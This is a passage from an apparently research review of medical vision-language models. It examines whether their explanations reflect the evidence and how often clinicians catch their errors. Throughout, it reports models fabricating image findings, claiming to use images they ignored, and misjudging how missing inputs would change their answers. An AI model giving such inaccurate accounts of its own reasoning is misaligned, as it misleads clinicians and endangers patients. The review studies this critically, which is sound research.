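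| System | Correct answers changed by matching swap (%) | Changed by opposite swap (%) | Changed by covering the marked region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 40.0 (only 25 answers) |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 17.7 | 59.5 | 6.3 |

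LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, regardless of the image. Mistral's answers changed about equally often after either swap, so they did not depend on the finding. The answers from Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen did depend on it, but about half of their originally correct answers stayed the same when the new X-ray made them wrong. Accuracy alone would not have revealed these failures. A version of MedGemma that cannot receive images scored 91.8% on questions in which the finding was always present, because it answered yes to nearly every question.

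A low figure in the last column of the table does not reliably show that a model ignored the visual evidence. The RAD-DINO classifier receives only the image, yet covering the marked region changed just 6.3% of its correct answers. Signs of disease may be visible elsewhere in the image, and in 176 of the 452 cases another marked region stayed uncovered. Removing one clue from a written case has the same limitation.

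On 200 cases, two radiologists answered 86% and 82% correctly, and the systems answered between 50% and 73% correctly. The systems were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in those that did not, so their confidence did not indicate whether they had used the image.

A model can look dependable because it ignores the image. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured how often medical models change their answers when the question is reworded. MedGemma-27B rarely changed its answers, but they matched those it gave without an image in 84% to 89% of cases, so some of its consistency may come from relying on the text.

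### Do the explanations follow the changes?

Lotfinia and colleagues examined only answers. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, also examined the chain-of-thought. They altered the text or image of chest X-ray questions, for instance by inserting a misleading cue, and scored the reasoning of six multimodal models for clinical fidelity, causal attribution (roughly, whether the reasoning identifies what influenced the answer) and how appropriate its expressed confidence was.

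Proprietary models scored 25.0% for attribution and open models 1.4%. Their fidelity scores were much closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%, and some open models matched proprietary ones in the accuracy of their answers. A hospital that chose among these models by accuracy could therefore pick one whose explanations almost never identify the right cause. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did. A model that acknowledged a planted cue did not necessarily base its reasoning on the X-ray.

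Moll and colleagues checked their scoring method against four radiologists' ratings of the same explanations. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two raters put the same items in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Agreement between the method and the radiologists was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for tone. All three values lay within the range of the radiologists' agreement with one another. The ratings support the scoring of attribution, but they give little support to the scoring of tone, because at least some of the radiologists hardly agreed with one another about it.

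In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist propose a way to measure the failure in the lung cancer example. They ask each question with the real image, a blank one and one from another question, and count how often a model describes visual evidence even though its answer is the same regardless of the image. Some of these cases will not be failures. For example, a model that correctly answers "no" to a question about pneumonia has little reason to change its answer when the image is blank.

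### Findings that are not in the picture

An explanation can also fail by naming something that isn't in the image, and detecting this takes no experiment. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems between December 2024 and March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0, Perplexity AI, Google Vision AI, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-Med-v1.5. The test used 180 selected X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from one German hospital, with a single decisive image for each case. Each system received every image twice, once alone and once with the patient's age, sex and complaint, for a total of 2,520 answers. Two radiologists compared the systems' descriptions with the images.

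17.3% of the answers gave the right diagnosis, and 74.4% contained a hallucination. Nearly all the hallucinations were fabricated findings. In 4.6% of answers, the model misidentified the body part or the type of scan, which a physician would notice more easily than a fabricated finding. Gemini 2.0 hallucinated least (51.7%) and Perplexity most (82.8%).

Clinical context raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0% and reduced the reported hallucination rate from 83.5% to 67.4%. (The count behind the 83.5% figure, 1,026 of 1,260 answers, comes to 81.4%, so the fall was probably 14 points, not 16.) These gains don't show that the models examined the images more closely, because with context they often cited the patient's symptoms or age instead of anything visible. A model that gets the diagnosis from the history will list the typical findings of that disease, and more of them will happen to be in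 the image. The prompts also differed in more than context, since only the one with context included a question about which finding had led to the diagnosis.

All seven systems are now old, but their successors still invent findings. *Trick-or-Treat* (November 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon on clinical photographs, alone or together with an X-ray. The models missed or invented important findings even when they had only the photograph. When the X-ray did not belong with the photograph, they sometimes described features in the photograph that fitted the X-ray's diagnosis. A second image can therefore lead a model to a false description, just as the text of a referral can, and the resulting explanation will look stronger because it cites two sources that appear to agree.

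Models also leave findings out. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases, each with a feature that tends to defeat pattern matching. The systems stopped reading an image at the first finding, and models from different companies missed the same things, which suggests that asking a second model is a weak safeguard. The cases were deliberately hard, so the results don't measure the error rate in ordinary practice.

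A model's explanation can be fluent even when it misdescribes the image. In *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini and a Claude model worked through published case reports. Their reasoning scored 4.54 and 4.29 for coherence, but only 12% and 6% of the image findings they named matched what the reports said about the figures. These percentages probably understate the models' accuracy somewhat, since a figure may show a finding that the article doesn't mention.

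### What models write about missing information

Some statements in an explanation concern the model's own use of the evidence, such as "the X-ray would not change my assessment". A radiologist cannot confirm this by looking at the X-ray, but an experimenter can, by supplying it. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, built a protocol on this idea. One of their tasks was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and its poster. For that task the steps were:

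1. Give the model only the summary.
2. Ask for its answer, for the answer it would give if it also had the poster, and for a verdict on whether the summary is sufficient.
3. In a separate run, give it both and ask only for the answer.
4. Compare the change it predicted with the change that occurred.

They ran the protocol on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, once with the summary missing and once with the poster missing. The other tasks were two kinds of mathematical problem, in which text and image carry the same information, and questions about driving scenes seen from six cameras. None of the tasks was medical. On the film task, the models predicted that their answer would change for a median of 9.6% of inputs, but it changed for a median of 70.1%. In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, more answers changed than the model had predicted, and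 in the other two no answers changed.

The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told the models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that hint for two of the models raised the predicted rate on films from 10.3% to 32.0%, which closed less than half of the gap. The request for a self-report alone also changed some answers, but the gap remained in checks that used the same prompt on both sides.

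Javadov and colleagues describe the models' warnings of insufficient evidence as precise but rare, though the precision depended on the task. On the film task, the models had warned about only 13.9% of the inputs for which the answer later changed. About 78% of the film answers with a warning changed, compared with about 70% of all film answers, so warnings placed at random would have been nearly as precise. The warnings were informative on the driving questions, where 100% of the flagged answers changed, compared with 29% of answers overall.

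The protocol also covers explanations that models give when they have both the summary and the poster. In 14.3% of film cases, the models implied that neither input alone would have produced their answer. When the researchers supplied each input alone, this was true in 38.0% of cases. A similar error in a clinic would be a report that credits the X-ray alone for a diagnosis that required both the X-ray and the patient's history.

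In October 2026, Kamalov applied the same logic to dementia and broke the reports down further than Javadov and colleagues did. He took the complete records of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and hid every combination of four costly tests (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and genotype). Four language models wrote reports that explained another program's predictions to a memory clinic physician, and a separate model split the reports into single claims. Some claims, for example, cite a test as evidence, while others concern whether a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov checked the second kind by restoring the hidden result, and a claim that a test would matter was correct if the predicted probability of dementia moved by at least 10 percentage points.

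When the prompt did not mention that tests were missing, the three open models acknowledged 48% of the absences. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%. But before any correction, claims about whether a missing test would matter were right only 27% to 41% of the time. Random guessing between the two possible answers would be right about 50% of the time, so these claims would mislead a physician deciding which test to order more often than guessing would.

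Kamalov then added a loop that returned each incorrect claim to the model with the reason, for up to three rounds. Accuracy rose to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the loop identifies incorrect claims using the hidden test result, which does not exist for a patient who never had the test. The high accuracy shows that Claude can accept corrections, but a clinic may be unable to obtain them.

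### Reading with the picture and without it

The radiologists who worked with von der Stück and colleagues also judged whether the findings in each description would be plausible for the model's diagnosis, regardless of whether they were in the image. This is close to what a doctor can do with the text alone. They judged 95.6% of Gemini 2.0's descriptions and 93.9% of ChatGPT-4o's to be plausible, even though about half of Gemini's answers contained a hallucination.

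A family doctor who has only a letter describing an X-ray can judge whether a "mass with spiky edges" suggests cancer, but a radiologist has to look at the X-ray to confirm that the mass exists.

Checking an explanation isn't easy even when the reader has the image. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of whether a figure in a scientific paper supports a claim about it. Many of the figures were medical scans. Twenty experts rated 240 explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. GPT-5-mini averaged 3.54, Pixtral-12B 3.41 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 3.38. The medical raters found numerical errors in the open models' explanations, including invented biological ranges. The ratings measure correctness, although the paper calls them faithfulness.

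The experts scored the models much closer together than an automatic judge did. The judge, a DeepSeek model, gave GPT-5-mini 9.43 out of 10 for correctness on the medical figures and Qwen 7.19. The ratings alone don't show whether the judge detected errors that the experts missed or gave higher scores to a style of writing that did not impress them.

In an earlier phase, pairs of experts independently judged whether a figure supported a claim, without seeing a label or explanation. On medical figures, they agreed with each other in 65.4% of cases. When experts could see the dataset's label, they agreed with it in 84.9% of cases. These rates are not directly comparable, because two experts who each matched the label 78% of the time, independently, would agree with each other only about 65% of the time. Compared with that 78%, agreement with the label was still about seven points higher when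 experts could see it. Ansari and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the easier task, but experts who see the label first may also be inclined to accept it.

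## How many errors do professionals catch, and what happens to the rest?

Junior clinicians working through simulated patient encounters caught only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, according to a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. Ashoo reports in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) that 13% of them caught none, and that the group did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

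The result on stakes is the most worrying, because people who rely on human review tend to assume that doctors look harder when a mistake would do more harm. The 13% who caught nothing are less striking. If each clinician met twelve hallucinations and had a 15.8% chance of catching each one, about 13% would catch none by chance. Ashoo, a physician, cautions that the results may not apply to experienced doctors. Ashoo also gives no false-alarm rate, which is needed to interpret the detection rate, since a clinician who flagged every sentence would catch every hallucination.

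Practising doctors did somewhat better in an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), but they too missed most of the errors. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-generated replies to patients' messages. Four replies contained a serious error. One misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty replies, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Afterwards, 90% of them said they trusted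 the AI's performance.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty replies unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the reply but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of review would count those replies as checked.

Readers do much better when their only task is to find errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right in radiology reports. The review reports that senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. Some of these errors are also easier to find than a fabricated finding, which may fit everything else in the text. A reader can spot a spelling mistake, or a report that mentions the left lung in one sentence and the right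 in the next, without seeing the X-ray.

### When the advice is wrong

A missed error does harm only if it affects what the clinician concludes or does. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) measured how errors in a model's recommendations affect diagnosis. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual medical references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

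Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points for the average score and 18.3 for the first-choice diagnosis.

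These averages understate what a wrong recommendation did, because they include three cases in which both groups received the same good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the whole loss fell on the other three, where it must have been twice as large:

average loss over six cases = (3 × 0 + 3 × loss on a faulty case) / 6.

The loss of 11.6 points in the average score therefore becomes about 23 points on the faulty cases, or 28 with the adjusted figure. For the first-choice diagnosis, the loss is 29 to 37 points, so physicians still got the diagnosis right in between 54% and 62% of the faulty cases. The assumption may not hold exactly, because a physician who noticed one error might have distrusted good advice on the next case. Part of the loss would then come from the unaltered cases.

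The effect on physicians who read the advice was probably larger. Only about 70% of those in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. If the others' scores were unaffected, those who consulted it scored roughly 33 to 40 points lower on a case with faulty advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference between the results with wrong and right advice may reflect how much the right advice helped. All 44 physicians had AI training and may have done better than untrained colleagues would have, so the trial cannot show that training made no difference to automation bias, although Ashoo cites it as evidence of that. It does show that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect them.

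Earlier experiments with medical images showed the same pattern. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested category on the scale they use to grade suspicion of breast cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them and made 12 of 40 wrong. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, counts this among several small or artificial studies that suggest harm but don't establish how large or lasting it is.

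Two other experiments allow the same comparison. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, ophthalmologists graded 120 photographs of the back of the eye, and 30% of the AI's judgments were wrong by design. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed autism with a decision support program. None of the three systems was a language model explaining its reasons.

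| Readers | Correct when the advice was right (%) | Correct when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3 | 45.5 |
| Ophthalmologists (glaucoma) | 63.9 | 47.9 |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5 | 40.0 |

In the glaucoma experiment, most of the gap between the two columns seems to come from right advice helping the ophthalmologists rather than wrong advice harming them. They had graded the same photographs without AI at least a week earlier and got 48.4% right, almost the same as their 47.9% with wrong advice. The comparison is rough, because the 48.4% covers all the photographs, not only those that later came with wrong advice.

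Experience only partly protected the radiologists, since even the very experienced group was right less than half the time when the advice was wrong. Very experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where an AI system raised false alarms on some brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. But the experiment had only nine readers, so one expert who resisted the false alarms could account for much of the difference.

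### Doctors who could see the outcomes

A doctor who follows wrong advice might still learn from what happens to the patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 practising doctors. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. Finally, the doctor rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

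Classifying patients as highly sensitive or not did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of the drug was 50 for both groups. The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and rated the drug at 69.5 for them. They treated 56% of the others and rated it at 51.

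In a real clinic, this would have harmed patients. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, or about five more in every 30. A doctor who noticed the difference might think it confirmed the label, although the doctor's own choices had caused all of it.

In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The doctors treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the rest. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was 0.

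Following the label also limited what the doctors could learn. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. The evidence against the label was easier to see, since treated patients recovered equally often in both groups. But each doctor saw so few patients that chance could obscure this pattern.

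Vinas and colleagues concede that the doctors may have deferred sensibly. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them that the system was experimental, and medicine trains doctors to follow established classifications. The participants were recruited through an online survey platform and described themselves as doctors. Sensible deference could explain why they followed the label at the start, but it explains their final ratings less well, because by then they had seen 60 outcomes and only had to say how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, doctors who thought well of AI did not follow the label measurably more than the others did, so choosing sceptical reviewers may not help much.

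### From a missed error to harm

The best-documented way that errors cause harm is by leading professionals to take a wrong action. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, but clinicians have also acted on wrong output from older software in real care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which software had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding. In another study it cites, false alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors.

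Advice can also raise a clinician's confidence without improving the answer. The clinicians who diagnosed autism were more confident with the program than without it (1.33 against 1.09 on average), and their confidence did not depend on whether its advice was right. The paper calls the rise significant, although the reported p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual threshold. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes residents who read mammograms again after seeing an AI's assessment. When they changed their confidence but not their classification, they most often said it was because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained much more confidence than accuracy from GPT-4's explanations, which suggests that written reasons have the same effect. Misplaced confidence could plausibly harm patients,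 because a confident doctor may not order another test or ask a colleague, but these studies did not measure that harm.

An error can also enter the patient's record. Suppose a family doctor pastes a model's phrase "asymmetric, irregular border" into a referral letter for a mole that is round and smooth. The model gave the phrase as a reason for its answer, but the next reader will take it as something the doctor saw. If a later summary repeats it, a third clinician may see it in both documents and think one confirms the other.

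Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied summaries of patients' hospital stays from 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, and attending physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated ones, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Together, the lighter editing and the extra inaccuracies suggest that the residents accepted text they should have corrected. Lighter editing alone wouldn't show this, because good drafts also need less editing. The attending physicians' findings also show that a second reader can catch some of the errors the first one misses.

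Most errors of this kind may be minor. The medical reference company epocrates reports on a pilot in which physicians used AI-generated text in the final note for 57% of 384 discharges. Reviewers who assessed the safety of 100 summaries in detail saw no potential for harm in 88 and likely moderate harm in one.

What happens to an error after the note is signed is mostly conjecture. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, describe how it could spread. It may be copied into a later note, summarised in a referral, or used as input by another AI system. A wrong dose in the note, for example, may reappear in the next medication list. Their account is credible because, as they point out, copying and pasting already spreads errors through electronic records. But they support it with argument rather than data, and call for studies that follow errors from the visit through the signed note to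 later care.

They also note that omissions are hard to detect because nothing in a note shows what is missing. If a model leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may never learn that the patient mentioned it. The doctor who saw the patient is best placed to notice the omission, and if it is missed then, it is unlikely to be caught later.

Readers who see a doctor's name under a note will probably assume that the doctor checked it, and may check it less carefully themselves. The signature may mislead them, since many physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment sent faulty replies under their own names without changing a word. That readers check signed notes less carefully is still a guess. Researchers could test it by giving clinicians the same faulty note with and without a colleague's signature and comparing how often they find the error.

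### A trial in which the notes did not change

The strongest contrary evidence comes from real consultations. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. PreA, which runs on an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini, writes a report with the patient's history, suggested tests and one to three possible diagnoses. Its reasoning gives the evidence for and against each one. The trial, in two Chinese hospitals in early 2025, included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. A third of the patients used PreA on their own, a third used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it.

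Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists had simply adopted PreA's assessments by training a program to distinguish the notes of patients who had used PreA from the notes of those who had not. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct, was 0.57. A coin toss would achieve the same score, because 576 of the 876 notes came from PreA patients. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ detectably between the two groups either. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the model's content.

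The trial provides good evidence that specialists did not copy the reports wholesale, but its design made copying difficult. The researchers showed specialists each report on the patient's phone to prevent copying, and the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on it. Doctors might behave differently in a hospital where the report appears inside the record with a button to insert it.

The test also provides little evidence about whether specialists followed PreA when it was wrong. If PreA usually suggested the diagnosis a specialist would have reached anyway, adopting its suggestions would not change the notes, and a few adopted errors would go undetected among hundreds of ordinary ones. The same specialists also saw patients from all three groups, so any habit they picked up from the reports could have affected how they treated patients who had no report.

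In a separate comparison, the specialists' notes agreed with PreA's diagnoses in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. The remaining notes had no entry to compare. When a specialist recorded a diagnosis, it therefore matched PreA's at least 92% of the time. Agreement would be this high if the specialists diagnosed independently and PreA was usually right, but also if they usually adopted its diagnoses. However, 63 of the 111 specialists named PreA's preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features, which suggests that the diagnoses had some influence on them.

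### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers plant errors so that they know where every error is, which makes detection easy to measure. But this also makes errors far more common than they are in practice. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases, Dratsch and colleagues in 30%, and 22% of the replies in Biro and colleagues' experiment were faulty. When Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, examined GPT-4's draft replies to patients in 2024, 7% would have been unsafe if sent unedited.

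Rarer errors may be harder to catch. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Vigilance could fall further in a clinic where 93% of drafts are safe. If physicians there missed two-thirds of the unsafe drafts, about 47 of every 1,000 replies sent to patients would be unsafe. The true number is probably lower, because doctors can decline to use a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent.

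Planted and natural errors also tend to occur in different cases. A researcher can plant an error by changing the advice in a case that the model solved, and a competent clinician can often solve such a case too. Natural errors are more common in hard cases, with unusual symptoms or missing information, where clinicians are also more likely to be wrong. This would make natural errors harder to catch. But a researcher may also choose an error because it is plausible, whereas some natural errors are glaring, such as the image descriptions in von der Stück and colleagues' test that named the wrong body part.

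Some results on natural errors are encouraging. Clinicians rejected three-quarters of the false readings of atrial fibrillation. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also describes a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-generated note, far longer than the specialists spent on PreA's reports.

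Both kinds of error are relatively easy to check. A cardiologist can look at the tracing, and a doctor who dictated a note roughly remembers what they said. A language model's argument for a diagnosis often has no original to compare it with. Ashoo describes the hardest case, in which every citation is genuine and every statement is defensible, but the conclusion does not follow. A physician may have to read the studies and rebuild the argument to find that error, and Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how often physicians succeed.

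## Do explanations lead to better medical decisions, and for whom?

An explanation can improve a doctor's decision by persuading the doctor to accept correct advice or by revealing a flaw in incorrect advice. People who rely on professional review usually hope for the second effect. To measure either one, researchers have to compare participants who receive advice with an explanation to participants who receive the advice alone. Most of the trials with planted errors did not make this comparison.

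In an early experiment, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI system. *From model failure to system harm* reports that the advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and that image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. Written explanations might protect better because they can make clear why a highlighted area matters, and two recent experiments tested this.

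### Radiologists and GPT-4's reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience to diagnose 20 cases each in an online vignette study. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a public collection of teaching cases. Each had about 55 words on the patient and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The advice came from a February 2024 release of GPT-4, which newer models have long outperformed.

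Chance decided which of four groups a radiologist joined:

- No AI (24 people).
- Standard output (24 people): a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, in about 63 words that often just repeated the case.
- Differential diagnosis (30 people): the five likeliest diagnoses in order, each with a short justification.
- Chain-of-thought (23 people): step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis, in about 189 words.

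The radiologists who read a chain-of-thought did best. They were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more often than those with the standard output (0.3 to 14.2). Neither of the other formats produced a statistically significant gain over no AI. Specialists reading cases from their own field also benefited from the chain-of-thought, gaining 13.0 points.

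| Advice | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | Gain over no AI (points) | Right diagnoses followed, explanation right / wrong (%) | Wrong diagnoses followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 15 | 5.0 | 90.1 / 81.2 | 25.0–30.6 |
| Differential diagnosis | 13 (first suggestion) | 2.5 | 87.7 / 75.0 | 63.3–80.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 16 | 12.2 | 90.8 / 94.0 | 30.4 |

The groups were small, and 42 of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part did not finish. If less patient radiologists gave up more often when they had 189 words to read per case, the chain-of-thought group would have ended up with more careful readers despite random assignment.

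### Did the reasoning help them spot errors?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column of the table supports this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far less often with a chain-of-thought than with the list, but no less often than with the standard output, which contained almost no explanation.

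The list therefore seems to have done harm, which is useful to know because doctors are trained to think in differential diagnoses. The researchers suggest that five named options discourage a reader from thinking of a sixth. This cannot fully explain the harm, because in three of the seven cases in which GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, its second was right, so the correct diagnosis was already on the list.

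Flaws in the reasoning also didn't put readers off. When a chain-of-thought ended in the right diagnosis, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was right and 94.0% of the time if it was wrong. Following it was the right decision for the hypothetical patients, but readers who judged an answer by its reasoning should have hesitated more over the faulty explanations, as readers of the two other formats apparently did.

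The published figures also allow a more direct test. Whenever GPT-4 was right, following it produced a correct answer, so the share of correct answers that came from following right advice is

share of cases GPT-4 got right × share of those diagnoses the radiologists followed.

- Standard output: 15/20 × 88.9% = 66.7%
- Chain-of-thought: 16/20 × 92.4% = 73.9%

(The rates 88.9% and 92.4% combine the two figures in the table's fourth column, weighted by the number of cases behind each. Only one split fits the percentages: 13 and 2 cases for the standard output, 8 and 8 for the chain-of-thought. Half of GPT-4's right diagnoses in the chain-of-thought group therefore came with a wrong explanation.)

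The chain-of-thought output had a 7.2-point advantage over the standard output, all of it from cases that GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. Cases it got wrong contributed about as many correct answers in both groups. Roughly 4.4 points arose because GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step, and 2.8 because radiologists in the chain-of-thought group accepted correct diagnoses a little more often.

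Radiologists can also override a wrong diagnosis without reaching the right one. The chain-of-thought group overrode GPT-4 in 64 of the 92 instances in which it was wrong. But GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so fewer than 28 of those overrides can have led to the right diagnosis, and most replaced one wrong answer with another.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to allow for GPT-4's greater accuracy in the chain-of-thought group by adjusting statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with a chain-of-thought as with the standard output. This is the best evidence that the reasoning itself helped. It does not show whether readers did better by rejecting wrong advice or by accepting right advice, though the calculation above suggests the latter.

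The researchers also repeated the comparison on the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good, or equally bad, in all three formats. The chain-of-thought no longer had a significant effect. Accuracy was 94.0% with it, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the standard output and 77.6% without AI. (The paper gives both of the last two figures for the standard output, but the lower one evidently belongs to the group without AI.) The researchers rightly object that this analysis leaves out the cases in which advice made the most difference. The percentages also correspond to only eight cases. GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all eight, because radiologists scored about 90% or more with every kind of advice, so these cases can't show whether reasoning helps a doctor catch a mistake.

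### Laypeople judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with other kinds, testing them on people with very different amounts of training. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, but the detailed figures here come from the December 2025 preprint.

The first group was 623 people without medical training. After a short lesson on the ABCDE criteria, they each looked at 12 photographs of moles and judged whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. An image classifier also classified every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on ten and wrong on two. Some participants saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Others also received a heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few bullet points written by GPT-4V, an early multimodal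 model from OpenAI.

AI advice raised the laypeople's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles, which they recognised 11.1 percentage points more often. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by a negligible 0.5 points. The advice would have spared people unnecessary worry and perhaps some biopsies, but it would not have helped them find more cancers.

| Advice | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Laypeople, overall | Physicians, overall |
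|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| With GPT-4V's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

(All figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. For physicians, only the diagnosis they put first counts.)

GPT-4V's text helped laypeople most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Neither difference from the plain prediction was statistically significant on its own, but the gap between the two situations was significantly wider with the text than without it, by 11.3 points (p = 0.032).

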